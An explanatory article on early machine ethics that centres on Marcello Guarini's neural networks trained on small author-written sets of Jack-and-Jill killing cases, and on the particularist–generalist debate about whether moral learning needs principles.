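# Moral case sets written by their authors in early machine ethics

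## How moral cases came to be used as training data

Machine ethics tries to give machines a way to tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable. In the anthology *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson say this can be done by giving the machine either ethical principles or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it encounters. Several early projects relied on cases, short descriptions of situations that were each paired with a moral judgment. The collections were small, often a few dozen cases, and in many projects the person who built the program also wrote the cases and decided the judgments.

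Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, gave moral cases to a neural network. He coded permissible cases as 1 and impermissible cases as −1. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) includes samples of this material. One sample, "Jill kills Jack to make money", is coded −1. In another, coded 1, Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved.

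A case's *verdict* is the judgment attached to it, here −1 or 1. Its *features* are the aspects of the case that the program can register. Guarini built all his cases to one pattern: an agent, an action, a second agent, then optionally one or more motives and one or more consequences. The agents are always Jack and Jill, and the action is always killing or allowing to die. The network could therefore register that Jill acted for money, but not that Jack was her brother or that she had promised to protect him, because the pattern has no place for either fact.

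The whole collection is the *case set*. A researcher normally divides it into *training cases*, which set the system up, and *test cases*, which stay out of training so that the researcher can see how the system judges situations it has not met. A system that gives the intended verdicts on the test cases shows *generalization*. The verdicts the researcher uses to train and score the system are the *ground truth*. The term describes how the verdicts are used and leaves open whether they are right. Hardly anyone would dispute a verdict of −1 for killing Jack for money. But Guarini's set also included killing to escape an imposed burden, his stand-in for abortion after rape, and he gave that case a verdict for the experiment while declining to take a side on the moral question.

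### Reasoning from cases, by hand and by machine

Long before computers, people practiced *casuistry*, which means settling a new moral question by comparing it with cases already settled. A casuist might begin with a killing that almost everyone excuses, such as killing an attacker when that is the only way to survive, and then change the circumstances so that the person attacked could have run away, or the attacker wanted only a purse. After each change, the casuist asks whether the original verdict still holds and, if not, what made the difference. The method flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, until Pascal's mockery of their laxer rulings helped turn its name into an insult. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore its reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with an American national commission on research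 with human subjects in the 1970s and had noticed that its members could often agree about a particular case while disagreeing about the principle behind it.

*Case-based reasoning* is the closest thing to this in computing. The program stores past cases with their outcomes. Given a new problem, it retrieves the most similar cases, then either adapts their solutions or sets out the similarities and differences for a human reader. Law was an obvious place to try the method because courts already argue from precedent. Kevin Ashley's research on legal argument, published in 1990, used what he called factors, which Guarini compares to moral considerations that support one side without settling the matter. A case-based program can find only the similarities that its encoding allows, so it cannot match two cases as broken promises if nobody recorded that a promise was made.

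A neural network uses cases differently. It consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that strengthens or weakens the signal passing along it. In *supervised learning*, the researcher turns a training case into numbers, feeds them into the network and compares the output with the verdict. If the verdict is −1 and the output is 0.3, the error is 1.3, and a training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The researcher repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times, until the outputs are close to the verdicts, then freezes the weights and presents the test cases.

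After training, the network has no stored cases to look up. Whatever it learned from them is spread across its weights. A case-based program can show the precedent it relied on, but a network like Guarini's produces a number and, as he acknowledges, cannot give reasons for it. This is a drawback in an adviser, but it was part of the attraction for one group of philosophers.

### Could anyone learn right from wrong without principles?

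This group was the *particularists*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who think morality is best understood in terms of moral principles, and particularists as those who deny this. Some versions of the denial are stronger than others. A cautious version, found in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism*, grants that there may be some moral principles but holds that rational moral thought in no way depends on having them.

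Guarini distinguishes two ways of reading a principle such as "killing is wrong". As a *total standard*, it has no exceptions, so if Jack killed Jill, he did wrong, and no further fact can change that conclusion. As a *contributory standard*, it means that killing always counts against an action, though something else may outweigh it. If Jill killed Jack in self-defence, the killing counts against what she did, the self-defence counts for it, and the verdict depends on which weighs more. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held a view of this second kind in the 1930s. He believed that general duties, such as gratitude, always carry some weight, but he did not think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what to do when they conflict.

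Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, also rejects contributory standards. His main argument is *holism* about reasons, the claim that a consideration that favours an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. The encyclopedia gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make it at a dull dinner, a reason against making it at a solemn moment, and no reason at all if it would also be cruel. Generalists answer that these changes may themselves follow rules. Even if humour counts only when the company is receptive and nobody gets hurt, someone could state that as a principle with conditions.

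Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) raised a different difficulty, about learning, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start from the way that moral judgments follow descriptive information. You might judge an act wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, change your mind on hearing that it saved a life, and change it back on hearing that many more people died as a result. A child hears a limited number of acts called right or wrong and must go on to judge acts nobody has mentioned, so something has to connect the old acts with the new ones. If it is a pattern in their describable features, the generalist will say that a principle could state it. If there is no pattern, it is hard to see what the child could have learned.

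Dancy's answer was published a year before the challenge itself, so the argument was evidently already in circulation. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) accepts that the charge needs a reply, but disputes its claim that only a generalist can admit the sort of similarity between instances that learning requires. In support, he points to neural networks, which learn from examples and extend what they have learned to new ones without anyone writing the relevant rules into them. Guarini restates this suggestion as a two-part hypothesis, that such networks might generalize from learned cases to new ones, and that they might do so without using general rules, principles or standards of any kind. He later built networks to test it.

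Three years earlier, in *Mind, morals, and reasons*, Guarini (1996) had already drawn on neural-network research to argue for a middle position, that moral knowledge is general but does not consist of exceptionless rules.

The two halves of the hypothesis need different evidence. Anyone with test cases can check the first by counting how many verdicts come out as intended. The second depends on what it means to use a rule. A network follows some rules, including the training algorithm and the equation that fixes how strongly each unit responds, but as Guarini notes, these are not moral rules. A harder problem is that a trained network is a fixed mathematical function from features to verdicts, which anyone could write out in full, including the weights. That function is a pattern, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that a pattern is all they asked for.

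The main question is whether that pattern counts as a principle. Both camps accept that some true generalizations do not. Most of them agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, which seems to guarantee that some enormous statement links every possible arrangement of the facts to its moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is generally agreed that such statements are not moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A page of connection weights looks much the same. But if an analyst could summarize the weights as "killing counts against, self-defence counts for", generalists could reasonably call that summary a principle. High scores on test cases cannot show which description fits a network, so somebody has to examine how it arrives at its verdicts.

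Generalists disagreed about how to answer the appeal to neural networks. Tsu's survey of the exchange, *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, reports that Jackson, Pettit and Smith defended a rule-based model of moral perception against *connectionism*, the approach that explains thinking by such networks. In 1996, Andy Clark instead accepted connectionism but denied that it makes moral rules marginal, arguing that people need rules to solve moral problems together. Tsu, who sides with the particularists, thinks the rules Clark has in mind are only summaries, too weak to threaten particularism. That may be right, but Clark's point does show a gap in the hypothesis, which covers how a single learner sorts cases and leaves out the arguments between people that make up much of moral thinking.

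### Churchland's account of moral learning

Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, who had been writing about neural networks and similarity since the 1980s, gave the fullest picture of what learning without rules would be like. *Rules*, a later statement of his view, treats moral knowledge as a skill, closer to playing basketball than to knowing a code. Nobody becomes a good point guard by memorizing instructions, and a player who had memorized ten thousand of them could not find the right one in time. Chimpanzees and wolves maintain a social order without a language for stating rules. Churchland also describes his family's Aunt Betty, who remained trustworthy, comforted crying children and divided the pastries fairly after a stroke left her unable to produce or understand language.

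These examples are good evidence that a person can act well without consulting rules in words, but they support less than he wants. They do not exclude regularities in how the brain weighs one thing against another that are not put into words, and a generalist would look for those. Similarly, speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though they may be unable to state the rule it breaks. Aunt Betty had also had intact language for decades before the stroke, so her case bears much more on how people use moral knowledge than on how they first acquire it.

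Churchland's positive account is more useful for understanding the early systems. He illustrates it with a simplified network that recognizes emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, each with 80 connections to the next layer (327,680 in total), and five output cells, one for each emotion. The network learns by gradually tuning those connections until they respond to the mouth and eyebrows and to almost nothing else. In the same way, he argues, experience of other people tunes the connections in a child's brain until the child has a large stock of *prototypes*, or typical situations, and understands each new situation by matching it to the closest one.

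Churchland holds that moral error is often misclassification, which more experience usually corrects. Suppose a schoolchild sees Johnny take a banana from beside Michael's lunch bag. The child immediately matches the scene to a prototype of theft, expects Michael to be upset, and thinks somebody ought to step in. The match may be wrong, since Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny that morning. As more of the story comes out and the child's expectations fail, the child switches to a different prototype.

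On this view, training a network on moral cases looks like a small version of moral education, but the resemblance has limits. The cartoon network starts from something like raw pixels and has to learn that eyebrows matter. Guarini's network received "to make money" as a ready-made unit, so a person had already identified the motive as relevant. A child in the classroom learns from other people's anger and gratitude as well as from correction, and isn't given a list of situations marked 1 and −1. A network trained on such a list can still provide an answer to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's question about carrying verdicts from old cases to new ones, but it explains much less about how a person comes to see a situation as theft in the first place.

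### The 2005 symposium and two reasons for building such systems

Philosophers and computer scientists had mostly approached these questions separately. Exceptions included Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992) and a 2002 workshop on ethics and decision-making in Baden-Baden. In 2005 Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, organized a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, as part of the autumn meetings of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their report on the event, *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), describes its purpose as clarifying the nature of the new field and discussing approaches to the field's ultimate goal, creating an ethical machine.

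Of the case-based systems, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO already existed by that date. The computer scientist Bruce McLaren developed both programs, which compared or retrieved ethical cases. Guarini's first network and MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for medical dilemmas, date from 2005 and 2006. Delphi, a far larger system trained on the judgments of paid raters, was released in 2021.

Guarini distinguishes practical from *reflexive* motives for work in machine ethics. A researcher with a practical motive wants a machine for some use, such as advising a nurse or governing a robot's behaviour. One with a reflexive motive builds a model, or thinks about how to build one, to understand ethics better. A researcher can have both. The Andersons' aim was mainly practical, but they also hoped that programming an ethical theory would expose its gaps. Guarini places his own research on the reflexive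 side.

How good a system's verdicts must be depends on its purpose. A program that advises on whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment needs verdicts that are correct, or at least ones that competent people would defend. A network built to find out whether learning requires principles needs only verdicts that form a pattern of judgment a person might plausibly hold. Such a network could get one new case in five wrong, which would make it a poor adviser, and still have carried something over from the cases it was trained on. A philosopher who thinks that impossible without principles would have to explain how it did so.

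## Guarini's first network: 22 cases of killing and allowing to die

Guarini built his first network to explore Dancy's suggestion that a neural network could learn to tell right from wrong without principles. He presented it at the 2005 symposium in Arlington and published an article on it the following year, *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. He reported that such a network might manage "nontrivial" classification, but that *reclassification*, or changing the verdict on a case already judged, was "more problematic" (Guarini 2006).

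The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, described the experiment in a lecture on building machines that make moral decisions. Guarini trained the network on 22 short cases, and Wallach gives these examples:

| Who acts | Action | Who dies | Consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | kills | Jill | innocent lives are saved | permissible |
| Jill | kills | Jack | innocent lives are saved | permissible |
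| Jack | kills | Jill | Jack makes lots of money | impermissible |

In an example that Guarini published later, Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge, and the verdict is impermissible.

The first two rows of the table describe the same situation, with Jack acting in one and Jill in the other. According to Wallach, Guarini usually included both versions of a case. If every case were paired this way, the 22 training cases would cover 11 different situations.

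*Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (Guarini, 2011) describes the dispute between particularists and generalists as a second-order one, about how best to understand and engage in ethical reasoning. The two sides do not disagree over verdicts like these. Two philosophers can agree that Jack may not kill Jill for money and still disagree about whether anyone needs a principle to see that.

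### Turning a case into numbers

The network cannot process English directly, so each phrase has its own *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. "Jack" has one vector, "kills" has another, and so does each motive and consequence. Guarini mentions in a later paper that early versions of the network had 14 possible phrases. The design is not specific to morality, and Guarini points out that it could also classify legal cases, since it requires only a description in vectors and a target output.

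The phrases are entered one at a time because their order matters. "Jack kills Jill" and "Jill kills Jack" contain the same three phrases, so a network that received them without their order could not distinguish Jill's death from Jack's. But when an ordinary network receives a later phrase, such as "innocent lives are saved", it retains nothing of "Jill" or "kills".

A *simple recurrent network* solves this with an extra set of units, called *context units*. A layer of *hidden units* between the input and the output combines the incoming numbers. After each phrase, the network copies the values of the hidden units into the context units, which feed them back in alongside the next phrase. Guarini describes the context units as a kind of working memory that stores past results while the network builds a representation of the whole case.

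In symbols, the standard form of the calculation at step *t* is:

h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t − 1))

y(t) = g(V·h(t))

Here x(t) is the vector for the current phrase, h(t) is the list of hidden values, and h(t − 1) is the copy saved from the step before. W, U and V are the tables of connection weights that training adjusts. The functions f and g squeeze the results into a limited range, and y(t) is the output. The weights stay the same from phrase to phrase, so "kills" has the same vector and passes through the same connections wherever it appears in the case, but it is combined with a different stored state.

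A toy version with a single hidden unit shows how the network processes a case such as "Jill kills Jack; innocent lives are saved". Suppose that training has given the network weights that turn "kills" into −0.8, "innocent lives are saved" into 1.5, and both names into 0. These numbers are invented for illustration. The function f is the hyperbolic tangent, a common choice that keeps every value between −1 and 1.

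| Step | Phrase | Contribution of the phrase | Carried over | New hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | kills | −0.8 | 0 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Jack | 0 | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| 4 | innocent lives are saved | 1.5 | −0.58 | 0.73 |

If the output equals the last hidden value, the network gives 0.73. This is on the permissible side of zero but below the target of 1, so further training would raise it. If the last phrase is instead "Jill makes lots of money" and contributes −0.5, the first three steps are unchanged, but the fourth gives −0.79, which is impermissible.

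This toy network behaves much as a generalist would expect. Killing always lowers the result and saving lives always raises it, so its weights can be described as two contributory standards. In a network with many hidden units, however, money could in principle count against an action after "kills" and make no difference after some other phrase, which is the sort of variation that Dancy's holism requires.

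Whether it learns to do so depends on the cases. In all three of Wallach's examples, the final phrase is enough to determine the verdict, and no phrase counts for one action and against another. A network could get all three right by giving each consequence a fixed value. Cases like these can show that a network has learned something from examples, but they don't require it to learn the context-dependence that separates Dancy from a generalist like Ross.

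### The 38 further cases

After training, Guarini tested the network on another 38 cases. Wallach says it was "relatively good" at sorting the permissible from the impermissible, but doesn't say how many errors it made. "Relatively good" could describe 30 correct answers or 36. Either score would also be hard to judge without knowing how many of the cases were impermissible. If 30 were, a network that always answered "impermissible" would get 30 right.

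Even so, any score better than guessing would support the first half of the hypothesis Guarini took from Dancy, the half about generalization. But some new cases are much easier than others. If the training cases include Jack killing Jill for money, the network can correctly classify a case in which Jill kills Jack for money just by ignoring who is who. It has to do more than that to classify a new combination of motives and consequences correctly.

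Wallach identifies only one source of error, a bias for or against one sex, which could appear when the training cases did not show Jack and Jill performing exactly the same permissible and impermissible actions. Suppose the training set contained only two cases, Jack killing Jill for money (impermissible) and Jill killing Jack to save innocent lives (permissible). The intended lesson is about money and lives, but a rule based on the killer's name fits both verdicts equally well. Training only reduces the error on the cases supplied, so it would not favor the intended lesson. A network that relied on the names would then tend to classify Jill's killing for money as permissible.

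With mirror-image cases, in which Jill is also condemned for killing for money and Jack is also excused for saving lives, the name of the person acting no longer helps to predict the verdict. In the toy network, this would keep the contribution of both names at 0.

But someone has to know in advance that sex should make no difference and choose the cases accordingly. Guarini's moral judgment therefore shaped both the verdicts and the choice of which cases to pair. For example, if a set paired Jack with Jill but always combined revenge with killing, the network could fail to distinguish revenge from killing, and its scores on similar cases would not reveal this.

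Wallach leaves open whether larger sets would remove such biases. Size alone would not, since a network could learn the same bias from a thousand unmatched cases as from two. A larger set helps if its cases vary enough to break up accidental pairings. With only 22 cases, an author can at least check for the obvious pairings by hand.

### Changing a verdict already given

At the 2005 symposium, Guarini considered the *contrast-case method* alongside his networks. In this method, a person compares two cases that are alike except for one feature and asks whether that feature can justify a difference in verdict. For example, someone who noticed that they had been harder on Jack than on Jill could compare the two cases, find that only the names differed, decide that names are irrelevant, and change one of their verdicts. Casuists did much the same when they altered a killing one circumstance at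 a time.

The method can have several results, depending on the pair:

- Jill kills Jack and saves innocent lives, or Jill kills Jack and makes money. The verdicts differ, and the consequence is a good reason for the difference, so both can stand.
- Jack kills Jill for money, or Jill kills Jack for money. If the verdicts differ, only the names are available to explain it, and one verdict has to change.
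- Jill kills Jack to escape a burden imposed on her, or Jill allows Jack to die to escape the same burden. Some people think that the difference between killing and allowing to die justifies different verdicts, and others do not.

The third pair comes from a well-known argument about abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked her readers to imagine waking up in hospital connected to a famous violinist. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you because he needs your body to stay alive, and he will die if you disconnect yourself. She suggested that this resembles pregnancy from rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, the woman may have an abortion, even if the fetus is a person. A common objection is that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion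 kills the fetus.

Guarini reports that some people who held that abortion after rape is wrong have changed their minds because of this comparison. He stresses that their earlier position was not contradictory, since "you may leave the violinist" and "she may not have an abortion" are claims about two different situations. But someone who admits that the two situations are alike in every way that matters morally has to find a difference they overlooked or give up one of the verdicts. The comparison doesn't settle which one, so a person could conclude that abortion is permissible after all, or that it would be wrong to leave the violinist.

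Guarini's network has no counterpart to this process. It handles each case separately and produces a number for it. If it classified the same act as wrong for Jack and acceptable for Jill, it would not compare the two results or detect the conflict. A researcher could change one of the target verdicts and retrain the network, but then the researcher would have compared the cases and decided which verdict to change. Wallach says that the network showed no aptitude for the "reassembly" of cases, apparently his term for reclassification, and explains that it could not deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts.

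It would be easy enough to add a program that looks for conflicts by searching for pairs of cases that differ in a single phrase but have opposite verdicts. It would find all three kinds of pair listed above, but would then need some way to tell them apart. The verdicts in the first pair should stay as they are, one verdict in the second must change, and the answer for the third depends on whether killing is worse than allowing to die. Someone who says that it is, or that names never matter, seems to be stating a principle. For Guarini, principles seem to matter most here, because people need them to pick out the morally relevant differences between similar cases.

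### What followed for Dancy

Guarini concluded in 2005 that particularists may be right about some things but may underrate the role of certain kinds of moral principle. His experiment gave some support to Dancy's particularism on learning but raised problems for it on revision.

Dancy could reply that a particularist can compare the violinist with the pregnant woman, decide that the difference between killing and allowing to die matters in this pair, and draw no conclusion about other pairs. Holism allows for that. But if nothing carries over between comparisons, someone who has worked out that names are irrelevant to killing for money would have to work it out again for killing out of revenge, and people don't seem to reason like that. A particularist can say that people learn to recognize which differences matter, much as Churchland's schoolchild learns to recognize theft, but this offers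 little help to someone who sees a difference between two cases where others see none.

The network's failure is weaker evidence against Dancy than it may appear. Guarini built the network to classify one case at a time, so it would have been unable to revise its verdicts whether or not revision requires principles. The argument for principles rests on the analysis of what people do with contrasting cases, which someone could accept or reject without running a simulation. As a working example of classification without revision, the network made it easier to see that Dancy's appeal to neural networks had covered only part of moral thinking.

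Wallach had a practical interest in the same gap. He reports that Guarini considered the missing ability essential for more "fleshed out" artificial moral agents. A nurse who disagreed with a machine's advice would want to know which feature of the patient's situation had led to it, and to have the machine reconsider if that feature turned out to be irrelevant.

Guarini later became more specific about the kind of principle he meant. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini, 2010) again uses simple recurrent networks to raise concerns about Dancy's suggestion, and gives a central role to *surveyable* standards, which are limited in length and complexity. It treats an argument from analogy as a judgment of similarity along several dimensions at once, and contributory standards as attempts to put those dimensions into words. For example, the standard "killing counts against an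 action" is short enough for two people to discuss while comparing the violinist with the pregnant woman.

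## Guarini's Moral Case Classifier: 59 training cases and 267 test cases

By 2013 Guarini had a larger version of his network, called the Moral Case Classifier, and had begun to examine its internal workings. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), he used 59 training cases and 267 test cases to ask whether contributory standards describe a trained network better than holism does.

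The classifier is still a simple recurrent network that reads a case phrase by phrase. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit, and Guarini could not get it to train reliably with fewer hidden units. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit and every hidden unit to the output, which makes 216 weights (8 × 24 + 24), not counting any from the context units. With so many weights and only 59 training cases, many different settings of the weights could produce the same training verdicts.

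The vocabulary has 18 phrases: two agents, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. Every training case has at least one motive or consequence, but Guarini also tested the network on cases with neither, such as "Jack kills Jill".

### Verdicts on unfinished cases

A recurrent network produces an output after every phrase, so the researcher has to decide what the output should be while the case is still incomplete. Guarini tried two methods. In *straight training*, the target is 0 until the last phrase arrives, when it becomes 1 or −1. In *subcase training*, the network learns to classify the case as it comes in. The table shows how each method might treat one case, using subcase targets invented for illustration.

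| Latest phrase | Straight target | Subcase target |
|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 0 | −1 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| the lives of many innocents are saved | 1 | 1 |

Guarini reports that subcase training succeeded with some networks that he could not train the straight way, and that it was faster whenever both methods worked. He used it for all the simulations in the 2013 paper.

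One likely reason is that straight training can set conflicting targets for the same input. Suppose that "Jill kills Jack to make money" is a complete case with a target of −1, and that a longer case opens with the same four phrases and then adds "many innocents suffer". After the fourth phrase, straight training sets a target of −1 in the short case and 0 in the long one. The network has received the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same output. If the two cases occur equally often, the output with the smallest squared error is −0.5, which is wrong for both. Subcase training can avoid the conflict by setting the target at −1 in both cases.

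But each verdict on a fragment is a further moral judgment by the author. The table lists a killing with no reason given as impermissible, though many people would say they needed to know more. The 59 training cases therefore contain more than 59 judgments.

Subcase training may also affect the kind of pattern the network learns. To revise its verdict after each phrase, the network has to detect what that phrase changes, which is close to what a contributory standard describes. If an analyst later finds something like contributory standards in the network, the training method may be partly responsible. Examining a network that learned by straight training would help show how much the method contributed.

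### The violinist and the pregnancy

The case set includes simplified versions of the two situations in Thomson's argument about abortion. Guarini labelled it permissible to allow someone to die when this frees another person from an imposed burden, as when a person disconnects the violinist. He labelled it impermissible to kill someone for the same freedom, which stands for abortion after rape. The labels represent the views of a person who accepts the first act and rejects the second but has not yet compared them.

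The training set contains four cases of each kind, and the test set contains 33 of each. The network gave the intended verdict on all 66 of these test cases, which make up about a quarter of the test set. The main text gives no overall score for the other 201.

Freedom from a burden appears equally often with both verdicts, so the network cannot use it to choose between them. It can use the action, because classifying every killing as impermissible and every allowing to die as permissible would get all 66 cases right. But that rule would fail elsewhere in the set, where Jill may kill Jack in self-defence and Jack may not allow Jill to die out of revenge.

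Guarini was more interested in how Thomson's comparison changes people's minds than in the score. It can change a person's mind only if they can see that the two cases are alike while still judging them differently. He wanted to know whether a network could also represent two cases as similar while classifying them differently.

### Measuring similarity inside the network

After the network processes the last phrase of a case, its 24 hidden units hold 24 numbers. Used as coordinates, these numbers make each case a point in a 24-dimensional space, where cases that the network represents similarly lie close together. Guarini never told the network which cases were similar; the arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts. He compares this with children, who recognize similarities although adults rarely teach them in detail what is similar to what.

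People cannot picture 24 dimensions, so Guarini used *principal component analysis*, which rotates the axes so that the first runs in the direction in which the cases vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. He then drew each of the 326 cases as a cone whose position, size, direction and colours showed its place on the first 14 axes. On the first axis, the impermissible cases all fell on one side of zero and the permissible ones on the other.

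That clean division is expected, because the single output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden values. Any network that gets the verdicts right must therefore put the two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The positions of individual cases are more informative, and he needed a measure of distance to analyze them.

He chose *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group relative to how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose a wide group has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and a narrow group has its centre at 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 6 is 4 units from the narrow group's centre and 6 units from the wide group's. But it is 4 standard deviations from the narrow group's centre and only 1.5 from the wide group's, so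 by Mahalanobis distance it is closer to the wide group.

For many dimensions the formula is:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of hidden values for a case, μ is the group's average, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each value varies within the group and how the values vary together.

Guarini applied the measure to a case he calls C, in which Jill kills Jack to obtain freedom from an imposed burden and, as a result, avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. C represents the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy after rape, with Jack as the fetus. Guarini had trained the network to classify C as impermissible, and it did, but by Mahalanobis distance C was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

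C was closer to the permissible group than to the impermissible one, but it still lay about 6 from the permissible group's centre. The average squared distance of a group's members from its centre is roughly the number of dimensions, so if Guarini used all 24 hidden values, a typical permissible case would lie about 4.9 (the square root of 24) from the centre. C would then be somewhat further out than most permissible cases, but it would fit the impermissible group much less well.

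C is also only one of 37 killings of this kind. The simplest version, "Jill kills Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results", lacks two points in C's favour, the nine months in bed and the invasion of privacy, so the network might place it somewhere else.

The mismatch still offers something the first network lacked, a possible sign that a person is open to changing their mind. Guarini suggests this may be so when a case is classified one way but lies nearer to cases with the opposite verdict. The mismatch could also help explain the direction in which someone reasons. A person with C on the wrong side might argue from the violinist to the pregnancy rather than the reverse. Another process would still have to use the distances to determine whether the likeness justified a change of verdict.

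### Killing alone, and freedom with no action

C combines an action that seems bad with results that seem good. Guarini considers three ways in which these could produce the verdict of impermissible:

- Killing counts for the act and freedom from the burden counts against it, and freedom carries more weight.
- Killing counts against the act and freedom from the burden counts for it, and killing carries more weight.
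- Neither counts separately, and killing-to-be-free-of-a-burden counts against the act as an indivisible whole.

(In setting out these options, he describes the case as coming out permissible. This appears to be a slip, because elsewhere in the same discussion he says that he trained the network to reject such killings and that it rejected all of them.)

To choose between the options, he tested the parts separately. He gave the network "Jack kills Jill" and "Jill kills Jack" with no motive or consequence, and it classified both as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a blank, a vector that the network had never received in training, and it classified "Jill ____ Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results" as permissible. These results suggest that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it.

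Subcase training complicates the result for bare killing. Guarini says that he never trained the network directly on such cases, but every case of killing in the training set opens with the same three phrases. If the target after those phrases had been 0, training would have pushed the output towards 0 rather than towards impermissible. A clear verdict of impermissible therefore suggests that the target was −1, in which case the test mostly reproduces a judgment that Guarini had already put into the training data.

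Another weakness is that the blank is still an unfamiliar vector of eight numbers that pass through trained weights, so it isn't equivalent to leaving out the action. If those numbers resembled the vector for "allows to die", the network could have output "permissible" for that reason. A useful control would be to put the same blank before "many innocents suffer". If the output changed to "impermissible", it would be much clearer that the consequence was responsible. It would be better still to repeat both tests with several different blanks.

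Dancy also objects more generally to testing features in isolation. Whether a promise gives someone a reason to act may depend on whether they can keep it. Setting aside every other relevant fact means setting aside that one too, so it makes no sense to ask what the promise contributes on its own. Guarini accepts this and proposes a modified test, which removes the other features that count for or against the act but keeps any *enabling conditions*, such as the ability to keep the promise. The bare-killing probe comes close to this test, since it removes every motive and consequence. But the vocabulary has no phrases for enabling conditions, so the probe cannot show whether the contribution of killing depends on any.

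### Why C lies where it does

The probes do not rule out that killing and freedom count separately when only one is present but as a single unit when both are. Guarini accepts that this is logically possible but argues against it from the arrangement of the cases. On the leading axis, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering generally move it the other way.

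Other axes show similar patterns. Among the permissible cases, those that involve freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives score high on the fifth axis, and those that involve both score higher still. The only other cases that score as high combine self-defence with the relief of extreme suffering, each of which also raises the score. These regular effects of adding a feature would be hard to explain if every combination were an indivisible whole.

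To explain C, he points out that the network has one set of weights leading to the hidden units, which determines where a case lies, and another leading from the hidden units to the output, which determines the verdict. He proposes that killing counts against the act and freedom counts for it at both stages, but their relative weight changes. With invented numbers, killing might contribute −2 and the various freedoms +3 at the hidden units, so C leans towards permissible. If the second set of weights turns these into −3 and +2, the verdict is impermissible.

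A simpler explanation involves no change in the moral weights. The output depends on only one direction in the space, while Mahalanobis distance depends on all of them. C shares a motive and two consequences with many permissible cases, so hidden units that only recorded the phrases would place C near those cases even if the phrases had no moral weight. Guarini traces C's position to the many training cases that contained these phrases, and notes that many of those cases were permissible.

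An analyst could check this by running the 326 cases through a network with random, untrained weights, or by measuring distances directly from the lists of phrases. If C was already closer to the permissible cases before training, its position would reflect the wording of the case set rather than anything learned from the verdicts. If it moved there only during training, his explanation would be much stronger.

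Guarini considers whether uneven numbers of cases could have produced the result, but rejects this because freedom from a burden occurs equally often in permissible and impermissible cases. Two groups of the same size can still differ in how widely they spread. As the example with the wide and narrow groups showed, Mahalanobis distance favours a wide group, so C could be closer to the permissible cases partly because those cases are more varied.

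Guarini is not committed to this measure and knows of no research on how people measure similarity between moral situations. In his view, a contributory standard is compatible with many measures, and a holist would still have to explain similarity without one. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but if a better measure put C among the impermissible cases, contributory standards would no longer be needed to explain C.

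Psychologists Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner had raised a different worry about such models, that a single overall distance does not show how two things are alike. Guarini replies that the separate axes preserve some of this information. For example, freedom from a burden shows up on the fifth axis and self-defence on others. An analyst can therefore examine what two cases have in common as well as how close they are.

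### How much holism the network rules out

Guarini defends a weak kind of contributory standard, which fixes only the direction in which a feature counts. Other features may amplify or reduce its contribution, whereas a strong standard also fixes how much the feature counts. For example, he suggests that planning may make killing worse when a bank robber plans to shoot the tellers, but less bad when a country fighting in self-defence plans carefully to keep its killing within the laws of war.

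This difference can be turned into a test. Take two cases that are identical except that one is a killing and the other an allowing to die. Let s be the network's score, with higher scores meaning more permissible, and let r be the rest of the case:

d(r) = s(allows to die, r) − s(kills, r)

If killing has a strong contributory standard relative to allowing to die, d(r) is the same positive number whatever the rest of the case contains. With a weak standard, d(r) is always positive but may vary in size. Under Dancy's holism, it can be zero or negative in some cases.

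Guarini says that killing "reliably" moves a case towards the impermissible side compared with similar cases without killing. This fits a weak standard, but he describes a general tendency and does not report the result for each pair. A single reversed pair would matter, because the disagreement is about whether exceptions can occur.

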